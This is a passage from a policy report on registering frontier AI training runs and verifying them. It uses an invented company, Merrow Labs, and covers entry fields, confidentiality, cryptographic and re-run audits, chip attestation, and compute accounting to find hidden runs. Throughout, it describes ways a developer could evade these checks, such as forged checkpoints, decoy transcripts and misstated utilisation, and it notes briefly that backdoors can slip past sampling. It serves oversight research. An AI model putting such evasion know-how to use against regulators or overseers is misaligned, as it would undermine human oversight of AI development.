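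The *Model Documentation Form*, a template in the EU's voluntary code of practice, has a similar field. The field covers only earlier models that were already on the market, so it leaves out a base model that a company kept in-house. Modified models may also go unrecorded because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is another 10^25 FLOP. A developer that had copied a rival's model without permission would also want to leave it off the list, and outsiders could not easily prove the omission.

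McKernon and colleagues propose grouping related models into families. A developer would file a full new entry only when a version exceeded the family's most capable member by about 20% in size, compute or data. This saves paperwork, but if each version becomes the baseline for the next, four successive increases of 19% would double the compute (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0) without a full entry. The twice-yearly updates they also propose would probably reveal this eventually, but comparing each version with the last full entry would reveal it sooner.

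### Dates, compute and hardware

For each phase of the run, the developer gives the planned and actual dates, the compute, and how it was counted. Officials use these figures to apply the threshold and to decide when an inspection would be worthwhile. The planned figures should stay in the record after the developer adds the actual ones, since researchers could detect switched outcomes in clinical trials only because registries kept the old entries.

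McKernon and colleagues would accept a compute figure within 10% of an independent assessment. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could then report 9.5 × 10^24 for a run of 1.05 × 10^25 and appear to be exempt, so the tolerance should not apply when deciding whether a run must be registered. Errors within the tolerances can also compound. The proposal allows errors of 10% in the number of weights and 5% in the number of training tokens. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, an official who multiplied those two figures by six could get a total 28% above the reported compute, even though all three reported figures were within their limits. Developers normally know the numbers of weights and tokens much more precisely, so a registry could set tighter limits.

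The EU's form requires more detail. The developer gives compute to two significant figures, explains how it measured or estimated the total, and states how long training took in days and in chip-days for each type of chip. The developer also reports the energy used, which the 2024 list omits. An energy figure is useful because it can be checked against the electricity supplier's own meter readings.

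McKernon and colleagues are wary of collecting hardware details. They would require the combined speed of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider, and they recommend, less strongly, recording the number and type of chips. They leave out locations because saboteurs and spies could use them, developers would resist, and officials would gain little at first. The last reason is much weaker for a registry of runs, because without an address inspectors would not know which site to visit and nobody could compare the entry with the building's electricity use. The registry should therefore require the address and keep it confidential.

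A developer that rents chips may have promised the cloud company to keep such details secret. Martinez describes a similar conflict under California's law between the rules on redaction and companies' confidentiality agreements. A registry law could avoid this conflict by stating that developers may not leave a field blank because of a private contract.

### Data, weights and use

A short summary of the training data lets an official repeat the compute calculation from the number of tokens. It also gives the types of data, which can point to a specialised danger, such as a model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses. McKernon and colleagues would have developers tick categories from a list, including data on biology and chemical toxicity, without naming sources or copyright owners. Annex XI also covers where the data came from, how the provider selected it and how it checked for unsuitable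 material and bias.

Nobody can read 30 trillion tokens, so an inspector could check only samples and the developer's own catalogue. Even an honest developer might not know whether to tick a box for biology data, because ordinary web text contains some biology. The box should therefore refer to collections that the developer assembled or bought for the purpose. Copyright questions matter, but they belong in a different filing, because a developer that feared a lawsuit would have a strong reason to describe its data vaguely.

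The next field records who holds the weights, at which sites and under what protection. Investigators would need this list first after a theft. The 2024 proposal includes a description of security measures but not a list of holders, whereas the abandoned American scheme covered both. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so an auditor who has checked the security of every declared copy still can't rule out an undeclared one.

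Each record should describe planned use inside the company separately from planned use outside it. For internal use, "research" is too vague, because officials would want to know whether staff will let the model change training code, run experiments unattended or work on its successor. The developer could also name any AI models that did substantial work on the run, which would fit the October 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation that DiMolfetta reported. Plans change for good reasons, so a wrong prediction should be an offence only if the developer fails to correct it. Officials could confirm the actual use through staff and internal logs.

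### Tests, incidents and changes

Before the run, the developer lists the tests it plans to run for dangerous capabilities and the results that would make it stop. Afterwards it adds the results. Neither existing list requires advance notice of tests. McKernon and colleagues would collect the results of whatever evaluations a developer had done, and Annex XI requires evaluation methods and results for models with systemic risk. Under either list, a developer could run twenty tests and leave out the worst result. With advance notice, an official can spot a missing test by comparing the planned tests with the reported ones, without access to the model, but would need that access to check the reported scores.

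If something goes wrong, the entry needs only a one-line description and the number of the full incident report. The developer should file an amendment within days if the expected compute rises by more than a fifth, the run or the weights move to another site, or the planned use changes. The Commerce Department's proposal (Federal Register, 2024) allowed 14 days to correct an incomplete filing, which is long compared with a five-week run. According to the law firm Kennedys, companies that sign the EU code promise to update their forms whenever something relevant changes and to keep old versions for ten years.

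A cancelled run stays in the record, with a note of whether the developer deleted the weights.

### A specimen entry

Merrow Labs, its suppliers and its models are invented. The company files two weeks before it starts, and changes its plans halfway through.

| Field | Notice, 1 February 2027 | Amendment, 10 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 2027-0018 | Same |
| Developer | Merrow Labs, Inc.; founders own 61%, Calder Fund 39% | Same |
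| Responsible officer | Ines Halloran, head of training; 24-hour telephone number | Same |
| Earlier models | Merrow 3, never released, which wrote part of the training data | Same |
| Data generation | 2 × 10^24 FLOP, in January | Same |
| Pretraining | 15 February to 6 March; 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Finished on 6 March; 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 to 14 March; 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 March to 6 April; 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
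| Total compute | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Counting method | Pretraining: 6 × 150 billion active weights × 30 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning: chips × peak speed × 25% utilisation × time | Same |
| Chips and site | 20,000 chips with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second (16-bit), rented from Tarn Compute at Alder Flats, Ohio | Same |
| Energy | 19,000 megawatt-hours | 36,000 megawatt-hours |
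| Training data | Text, code and images; Merrow 3 wrote 20%; no special biological or chemical collections | Same |
| Weights | Alder Flats only; 14 staff have access | Second copy at Merrow's head office; 40 staff have access |
| Planned use | Public release in June | Internal only, from 7 April, to write and test training code |
| Tests | Hacking and biological weapons, before release | Same tests before internal use, plus a test for sabotage of code |
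| Incidents | None | 5 March: a supplier's account tried to copy the weights; incident report 112 |

An official can do a first check at a desk by comparing two estimates of the compute used. Pretraining took 20,000 chips for 20 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 2.76 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within 3% of the figure Merrow calculated from weights and tokens. The match shows that the entry is consistent, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true, because a company could invent numbers that match.

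The amendment raises the total compute by 57%, but the change in use is more important. Merrow no longer plans to release the model and will instead use it to work on the company's own training code.

### What the existing lists would miss

McKernon and colleagues would require a filing only before public release, so Merrow's run would never appear in their registry, even if the threshold were low enough to cover it. Better fields would not help, because the developer would never have to fill them in.

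In Europe, Merrow could argue that a tool for its own engineers falls outside the AI Act. If it released the model a year later, it would have to document the compute and time used in training, but Annex XI has no field for what the model did inside the company before release.

| Subject | McKernon and colleagues | Annex XI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name, registration number, address and contacts; owners optional | No field |
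| Run and earlier models | Model family and version | No field, though the code's form covers earlier models on the market |
| Dates | Deployment | Release and length of training |
| Compute and energy | Total compute, including post-training | Total compute and energy |
| Chips and sites | Cluster speed and cloud provider; chips a weaker recommendation; no sites | No specific field |
| Design | Weights, architecture and inputs | Weights, architecture, training methods and reasons for design choices |
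| Data | Amount and types | Amount, types, sources and selection |
| Weights | Security measures; whether the public can download them | Licence |
| Use | Purpose, known alternative uses and monitoring after release | Intended tasks and acceptable-use policy |
| Tests | Results of any the developer did | Methods and results, for models with systemic risk |

Annex XI requires more detail about design and data, but under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies keep those details themselves until the AI Office requests them. A registry of runs can also leave design details with the developer. An official can know that a large run is under way without knowing how many layers the model has, and that number would be valuable to a rival.

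### What to publish

McKernon and colleagues would at first let the public look up whether a model's developer had registered it, and keep everything else secret. Customers could check a model they already knew by name, but the lookup would not reveal unreleased models, and outsiders could not measure compliance as they did for clinical trials. The White House's testing framework has a similar problem. Conner pointed out that because it is unpublished, outsiders are unsure which models it covers.

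Publishing every record in full would cause harm. A rival could infer a product launch from a run's date and size and might rush its own model in response. Criminals could learn from detailed test results which models were worth misusing. Publishing industry totals instead would not fully solve the problem, because if only two companies filed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

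A registry could divide each entry into three parts:

| Subject | Public | Confidential, held by the registry | Kept by the developer for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and parent company | Owners, responsible officer and contacts | Internal rules on who can stop a run |
| Run | Number, registration date and status | Earlier models, including unreleased ones | Log of saved versions |
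| Dates and compute | Compute to the nearest power of ten, after the run | Planned and actual figures by phase | Cluster logs |
| Chips and sites | Country | Type, number and address | Rental contracts and meter readings |
| Data | Nothing | Amount, types and share written by AI | Catalogue and samples |
| Weights | Nothing | Holders, sites and level of security | Security plan and access records |
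| Use | Whether the developer has released the model | Planned and actual internal use | Permissions the model has |
| Tests | Names of tests, after the run | Results and stopping points | Test questions and full transcripts |
| Incidents and changes | Cancellation | Amendments and incident numbers | Internal investigations |

With the public column, a researcher could count late filings, and an engineer could notice that their own run was missing. A rival would learn that Merrow had begun a large run in February, which would put Merrow at a disadvantage, but the rival would not learn the run's size until it had ended.

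Lawmakers have tended to prefer secrecy. An analysis by the California Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 replaced public disclosure of assessments of internal risk with confidential summaries for a state office. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

Trade secret law could make an early promise of secrecy hard to reverse. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and gains commercially from doing so. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability may qualify. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data Monsanto had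 submitted under a promise of secrecy, because publishing it would take the company's property. Data that Monsanto submitted after the promise ended had no such protection. In 2002 an appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though there was no explicit promise of secrecy.

A registry that initially guaranteed complete confidentiality might therefore be unable to publish its old entries later. The law should state from the start which fields will become public and when. For published safety policies, Hattingh also recommends an exception for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and a procedure for the state to challenge a company's redactions. Both ideas would suit the public part of a registry.

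### If someone hacks the registry

A confidential registry would record the locations of the world's most valuable model weights in one place. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge the danger and cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. They also mention the chemical security programme CFATS as a precedent for storing sensitive information securely, but in January 2024 hackers got into the online system that held its Top-Screen filings. Officials found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but warned that they might have had access to the filings.

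In its proposal, the Commerce Department called the information it wanted to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, but told companies to send their first notices by email.

The safest approach is to collect less. A list showing which data centres hold which weights would help a thief, even though the location of a large data centre is rarely secret, and a plan of the locks and alarms would help even more. The registry can record that Merrow meets a certain level on a published security scale and leave the plan with the company. Officials can also store addresses separately from the rest of each entry, so that one stolen password does not expose both.

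The registry can hold a digital fingerprint of each document that stays with the developer. Software calculates this short code from the file, and changing even one character produces a different code. An inspector who obtains Merrow's security plan a year later can confirm that it is the version Merrow had when it filed, although the plan may have been false from the start.

Sharing entries creates a further risk because every copy must be protected. But the chemical registries worked less well when agencies kept their lists from one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would probably be safer than each state building its own.

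### A short record or a long one

McKernon and colleagues argue for a minimal record, though their own list covers eleven subjects. They say unnecessary questions slow developers down, burden officials and strengthen opposition to the registry. The burden on companies is not the best argument for a short record, because it is small next to the cost of a training run. The Commerce Department estimated that its scheme would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. With no more than 15 companies, that averages at least 330 hours each, or about two months' work for one person. Merrow's run would cost about $96 million at $4 per chip-hour. When California's law passed, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law that the companies it covered were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025).

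Software could reduce the work further. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that automatically records a run's data, settings and results and signs the record. So far it handles only simple tasks and users cannot run their own code on it, so it is far from ready for use on a frontier developer's cluster.

Supporters of more detailed records think short filings leave officials dependent on luck. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), says disclosure is valuable partly because it provides evidence for later policy. A one-page notice could show officials that large runs were becoming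 more common, but not whether the models were becoming more dangerous or which precautions worked.

Recording more detail does not by itself solve the verification problem. Texas had a record of the West Fertilizer Company's ammonium nitrate, but the county's emergency plan still left the company out. Compliance is also worse with longer forms, judging by clinical trials, where sponsors registered most trials on time but posted most results late or not at all.

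The two sides disagree less if a developer already has the long record and only has to file the short one. A developer that sells in Europe must write most of the technical documentation anyway. It could file the confidential fields before the run and keep the rest ready for inspection. However, officials may never ask to see the rest, and a company that goes bankrupt may lose its files. The law could require a failing developer to hand them over. It could also require officials to inspect the full records of a few randomly chosen runs each year, so that no developer could assume its record would go unread.

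## Checking that a registered run is described truthfully

An inspector with access to a developer's full record still needs a way to check whether it is true. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) thought it was unclear what a registry that tracks models over time should store or how anyone could verify its contents. Researchers have since tested several ways to verify a declared training run, but only on models much smaller than those a registry would cover. Finding undeclared runs is a separate problem.

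### Numbers that should agree

The easiest check is to calculate the average power per chip from the figures in the entry. Merrow Labs, the invented company in the specimen entry, reported 20,000 chips, 50 days of training and 36,000 megawatt-hours. This works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is believable for an AI chip with its share of networking and cooling. An official should call the company if the result is as low as 0.3 kilowatts or as high as 6.

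Other errors would be harder to spot. Merrow calculated the compute for reinforcement learning by assuming 25% utilisation. If the true figure was 40%, the whole run took about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5.5 × 10^25. The dates and the number of chips would be the same, and the electricity use might not reveal the error, because chips also draw power while they wait for data.

If the developer also hands over saved copies of the weights, software can look for signs of forgery. A developer that skipped part of the training might fill the gap by copying an earlier stretch of the record. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a test that compares each saved copy with the one made exactly one pass through the data earlier. The weights never repeat in honest training, so a long run of near matches is suspicious. The test works well against crude forgeries, but a developer that knew about it could evade it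 by altering the copies slightly.

### Invoices, logs and staff

Merrow rented its chips from Tarn Compute, so Tarn has its own record of the run. Tarn's invoices should add up to about 24 million chip-hours, and Merrow could not falsify them without Tarn's help. When a developer owns its data centre, the only remaining records are the electricity supplier's meter readings and the developer's own logs. The logs could settle the question about utilisation, but the developer's engineers control the software that writes them.

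Engineers can also reveal that a run was described falsely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well and point out that both have strong precedents. Forging months of logs would probably involve several people, any of whom might later leave the company on bad terms.

These methods work for a model of any size without showing inspectors the weights, but inspectors need the legal power to enter the site, copy records and question staff. The main weakness is that an invoice shows how long the chips were in use, but not what they were computing. Merrow could have used a quarter of its 24 million chip-hours to train a second, unregistered model.

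### Hashes filed during the run

Hashes, the digital fingerprints that a registry can hold for documents, can also fix the contents of a run while it is under way. Training software regularly saves the state of the run, meaning the weights and everything else it needs to resume, such as its place in the data. Merrow would calculate a hash of each saved state and each batch of data, and send the registry only the hashes. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long even for a 2-terabyte file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

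Merrow can also combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. If an inspector later asks for one of 100,000 saved states, Merrow provides that state and the 17 other hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. The inspector can confirm that the state was part of the original record without seeing the other 99,999.

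A developer that files hashes during the run cannot rewrite the record after learning what an inspector wants to see. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a stricter scheme, in which a hash of the whole dataset determines both the random starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later swaps a single document, the required order changes completely and no longer fits the saved states.

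Hashes only prevent later changes, so someone still has to compare the record with the computation. Requiring hashes from the registry's first day still makes sense, because nobody can file them afterwards. If developers also keep the saved states, officials who cannot re-run training today could check this year's runs later.

### Re-running a random sample

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that developers keep a training transcript containing the run's settings, its data in order, and a series of saved states. An inspector loads one saved state, repeats the training up to the next one, and checks whether the results match. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only randomly chosen segments.

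Suppose a transcript has 100,000 segments of equal size and 1% of them are false. Each random pick has a 99% chance of being true, so the chance that 300 picks include at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Re-running those 300 segments takes 0.3% of the run's compute. For Merrow, that is 72,000 chip-hours, or about $290,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

The exact formula, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use to plan their audits, allows for the fact that an inspector would not pick the same segment twice. If *k* of *N* segments are false and the inspector checks *s* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

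1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) ÷ C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The result depends heavily on how much of the record is false:

| False segments out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Sampling therefore detects widespread falsehoods well but often misses small ones. It is useful for checking a registry's compute figure, since a large lie about compute would normally affect many segments. It is much less useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase in the prompt, because a developer can plant one with only a few pieces of training data.

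The calculation also assumes that the developer files the hashes before the inspector draws the sample and cannot predict the draw. Each segment must start from the state where the previous one ended, and the last must end with the model that the company uses. The first segment must start from random weights that the inspector can regenerate. Otherwise, Merrow could do half the training without reporting it and declare the result as its starting point.

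Storage is a practical obstacle. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone in 100,000 saved states would take up 200 petabytes. Saving only 1,000 states would reduce that to 2 petabytes, but each segment would be a hundred times longer. If ten of the 1,000 segments were false, an inspector would have to re-run about 260 of them, a quarter of the whole run, to have a 95% chance of finding one.

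### Why an honest re-run can differ

The calculation also assumes that false segments always fail and honest ones always pass. In practice, two honest runs can differ slightly, because computers round nearly every result, so the order of operations can change the answer. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Different chips split long sums in different ways, and *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the small discrepancies can accumulate over a run into different weights.

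An inspector can allow for this by setting a tolerance. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated honest training on ten types of chip and measured how much the gradients differed, which are the numbers that determine how far and in which direction to adjust each weight. They set a tolerance from these differences, and in the worst of four tests 0.433% of honest checks fell outside it.

At this rate, an honest developer facing 300 checks would fail at least one about 73% of the time. When the researchers tripled the limit and applied it to settings other than the one they had calibrated it for, the average rate was 0.055%. At that rate, about 15% of honest developers would still fail at least one of 300 checks. A failed check should therefore lead to a second re-run on different hardware before anyone discusses penalties.

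A wider tolerance also makes cheating easier, since a dishonest developer could make many small changes that each stay within the limit. Su and colleagues tested attacks by someone who knew the limit and tried to alter the model's behaviour without exceeding it. None succeeded, but the largest model in the tests had 4 billion weights.

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens using software that fixes the order of every operation. Anyone can repeat any of its roughly 81,000 steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. They published all the data and a saved state for every hundred steps, so their method offers no confidentiality. Training also took about five times as long as it would with well-optimised software. At that rate, Merrow's $96 million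 run would cost $480 million.

Xia and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee that requires the inspector to use the same type of chip and software as the developer. Their method slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. That is a much smaller slowdown than with a method that works on all hardware, but a government might have to buy or borrow each developer's type of chip.

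### How far the experiments have got

In their main test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods in the record. An independent program then drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the recorded size of the change to the weights was zero but the re-run produced 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two falsehoods caught them too.

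The researchers also tried to reduce the work by checking unusual-looking steps first. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the trainer had secretly changed the size of the adjustments. When the trainer had skipped updates instead, the false steps did not look unusual and the audit took 38% longer. These comparisons relied on knowing in advance which steps were false, so a real inspector could not count on the same reductions. Some random checks are still needed, because the developer supplies the figures used to judge whether a step looks unusual.

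Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less compute and that an inspector can apply to every segment. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If a saved state shows no such advantage on the data the developer says it just used, the developer probably skipped the data or invented the state. Testing 1% of the data in each segment adds about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The test cannot detect extra data, because the inspector does not know which text to try.

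*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks a run during training. It calculates a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates. It detected nearly all secret data substitutions that were large enough to matter, and it lets outsiders ask whether a particular text was in the training data. The practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter this program. That assumption is much less safe when the trainer is a frontier developer with hundreds of skilled engineers.

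| Experiment | Largest model | Type of training | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | Pretraining | 1.3% of compute, before any re-runs |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion | Fine-tuning | 14% more computation |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for exact re-runs | Fine-tuning | 13% to 50% more training time at 7 billion |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Pretraining | Up to 19% more training time |
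| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Pretraining | About five times the training time |

This evidence comes from runs much smaller than a frontier run. By the usual rule of thumb, OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/2,600 of a 10^25 FLOP threshold. Larger runs use thousands of chips that must constantly exchange data, and nobody knows whether the overhead would stay the same.

Another gap is reinforcement learning, which Choi and colleagues exclude because the model produces its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance. The later experiments also used fixed sets of text or images. In Merrow's amended entry, reinforcement learning accounts for nearly half the compute. A developer could save every attempt the model makes and let an inspector re-run the updates, but someone would also have to check that the model produced those attempts.

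### Protecting the developer's secrets

To re-run a segment, an inspector needs the data, weights and code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests re-running it on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would bring in the files, software would compare them with the filed hashes and repeat the training, and only the result would leave the building. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. Sharing a cluster should be easier for a government and a company subject to its laws, though the cluster would still need enough chips to hold the model.

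A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to hand over the files. It is a mathematical proof that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step this way. It calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, because only a small add-on to the model changes. However, producing the proofs is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and a model with a trillion weights is a hundred thousand times larger.

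According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that takes less computation and shows that a hidden model reaches a stated score on chosen text. A registry could use it to confirm a reported test score, but not to check how the developer trained the model or how much compute that took.

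### Records signed by the training platform

A registry could have someone other than the developer write the record, instead of checking the developer's record afterwards. AIBoMGen, the prototype by Vandendriessche and colleagues, runs the training job itself and writes the record. It signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that AIBoMGen issued it and that nobody has changed it since. In tests on simple tasks, AIBoMGen reliably detected altered files and added almost nothing to the training time.

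The design needs the ban on users' own code, because a user who could run any code on the platform could also falsify the record. A frontier developer could not work under this ban, because it writes its own training software and changes it constantly.

The platform's owner also has to be trustworthy. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a government consumer protection agency backing the service. A cloud company such as Tarn could do the same for customers who rent its chips, although it would have some reason to please a customer that spends $96 million. If a developer uses its own data centre, a signature from its own platform would add little assurance.

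### Records signed by the chips

The chips could sign the record. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It holds a secret key and can sign a statement, called an attestation, that a program with a certain hash turned certain inputs into certain outputs. If this worked throughout a large cluster, inspectors could confirm every segment instead of a sample, without seeing the data or weights.

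So far this kind of check works on a smaller scale. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AICert, which uses a security chip to link a run's settings, data hashes and final weights. It covers only fine-tuning inside a ready-made software package. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing hardware lacked the necessary firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, and that the extra computation might be too great in the largest clusters.

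Security is a harder problem, because anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false statements with it, and researchers have repeatedly extracted information from protected areas. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current AI chips could resist a well-resourced government. Shavit points out that a developer has unlimited physical access to its own chips and could eventually defeat these protections. But most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors who examined a random selection might find traces of tampering.

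Shavit also proposes a simpler scheme, in which each chip's firmware would store a hash of the part of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would then have to produce a training transcript that leads to those exact weights. With re-running alone, a developer could keep a perfect transcript of a small decoy run while using its chips for something else. The hashes would address this weakness. The scheme would require new firmware that the developer could not replace, and nobody has yet demonstrated it on a large run.

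### Purpose and dangerous abilities

Even a perfect check of the computation would leave part of Merrow's entry unverified. The company wrote that its staff would use the model to write and test training code. An inspector who re-ran every segment would know exactly how Merrow made the model, but not whether someone would use it next month to look for security holes in other companies' systems. Only later inspections of how the company uses the model could show that.

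The tests in this section also don't detect dangerous abilities. A developer that openly declares a collection of virus genomes and trains on it exactly as described would pass all of them. Somebody has to examine the finished model, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such evaluations is still at an early stage. Testers can use the hash of the final weights to confirm that the model they have been given is the one the registered run produced.

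## Finding training runs that were never registered

An inspector can check Merrow Labs' account of its training run only because Merrow filed one. If a developer never files, officials have no account to check. The run is also harder to notice than a pirate radio station or an unmarked plane, because a training run broadcasts no signal and passes through no airport.

An unregistered training run still needs a lot of equipment. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts a month occupies about 50,000 of the chips in earlier examples, which cost about $139 million to rent and draw 75 megawatts at the rate in Merrow's entry. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs a tenth as much. Somebody has to sell or rent out the chips, supply the electricity, provide the building and pay the engineers, so other people and companies hold records of the run even if it was never registered. *Verifying Restrictions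 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, so most search methods start with them.

### Known sites, unknown sites and six ways to look

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, contains the most detailed framework for this search. The framework is meant for agreements between states and covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, roughly the scale of a registrable run.

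A developer can hide a training run in a data centre that officials know about, by claiming that the chips are doing something else, or in one that officials don't know exists. Inspectors have to account for how the chips' time was used, and if the site is unknown, they have to find the chips first.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of checks, and think that each could eventually cover both problems.

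| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | Readiness and main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of everything they run, or refuse work without approval | Needs major research; current chips are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware beside the chips |
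| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how hard the chips worked | Unsolved problems of interpretation; small runs fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a run they know about | Ready to use; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Simple and well tried; some people lie convincingly |
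| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercept messages | Already exists; outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Only the three layers that rely on people could start soon. Also, nobody can attach a network tap or meter to a chip they have not found. For unknown sites, the framework therefore pairs these devices with tracking each chip from the factory, or with servers that stop working without approval.

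Baker and colleagues call satellite images and financial audits supplements to the six because a determined government could get round both. That standard is probably too strict for a national registry, where the likely evader is a company with ordinary suppliers and accountants.

### Adding up the work of known chips

Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and that they average 40% utilisation. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they can perform

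100,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The company's declared training and its service to users account for 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is enough for another run above 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting.

The result depends heavily on the utilisation figure:

| Average utilisation | Work the chips could do in 90 days | Left unexplained |
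|---|---|---|
| 32% | 5.0 × 10^26 | Almost nothing |
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 45% | 7.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

If an inspector assumes 40% utilisation when an honest company's chips average 32%, the company will appear to have hidden a large run. A dishonest company whose chips average 40% can conceal a run by persuading the inspector that they average 32%. Baker and colleagues report that real utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

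A threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes the task much harder, because a run of that size would use only 1.6% of what these chips can do in 90 days. To rule one out, the inspector would have to know average utilisation to within about 0.6 percentage points. Compute accounting could therefore reveal a very large hidden run at a big company, but not one just above the lower threshold.

An inspector could assume that the company did its declared work efficiently, rather than rely on the company's own figure. The 100,000 chips were available for 216 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, which is common in training, the declared work should have taken 139 million chip-hours, leaving 77 million for the company to explain. This makes it hard to hide a run by pretending to be inefficient, but a company that really is inefficient will also fail the test. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such companies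 technical help, which would also cut their costs.

Measuring electricity also produces errors, although it seems more direct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a data centre uses 20% to 50% more power than its computing equipment alone, mostly because of cooling. If the electricity supplier's meter shows 100 megawatts, the computers may be using anything from 67 to 83. This range is wider than the gap in the example, so inspectors would need meters on the servers themselves.

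Even perfect meters would not show whether the gap comes from a hidden run. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, which can raise the work from six FLOP per weight per token to eight. If training makes up 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP of the declared total, the repeated calculations would add another 1.0 × 10^26, enough to explain most of the gap.

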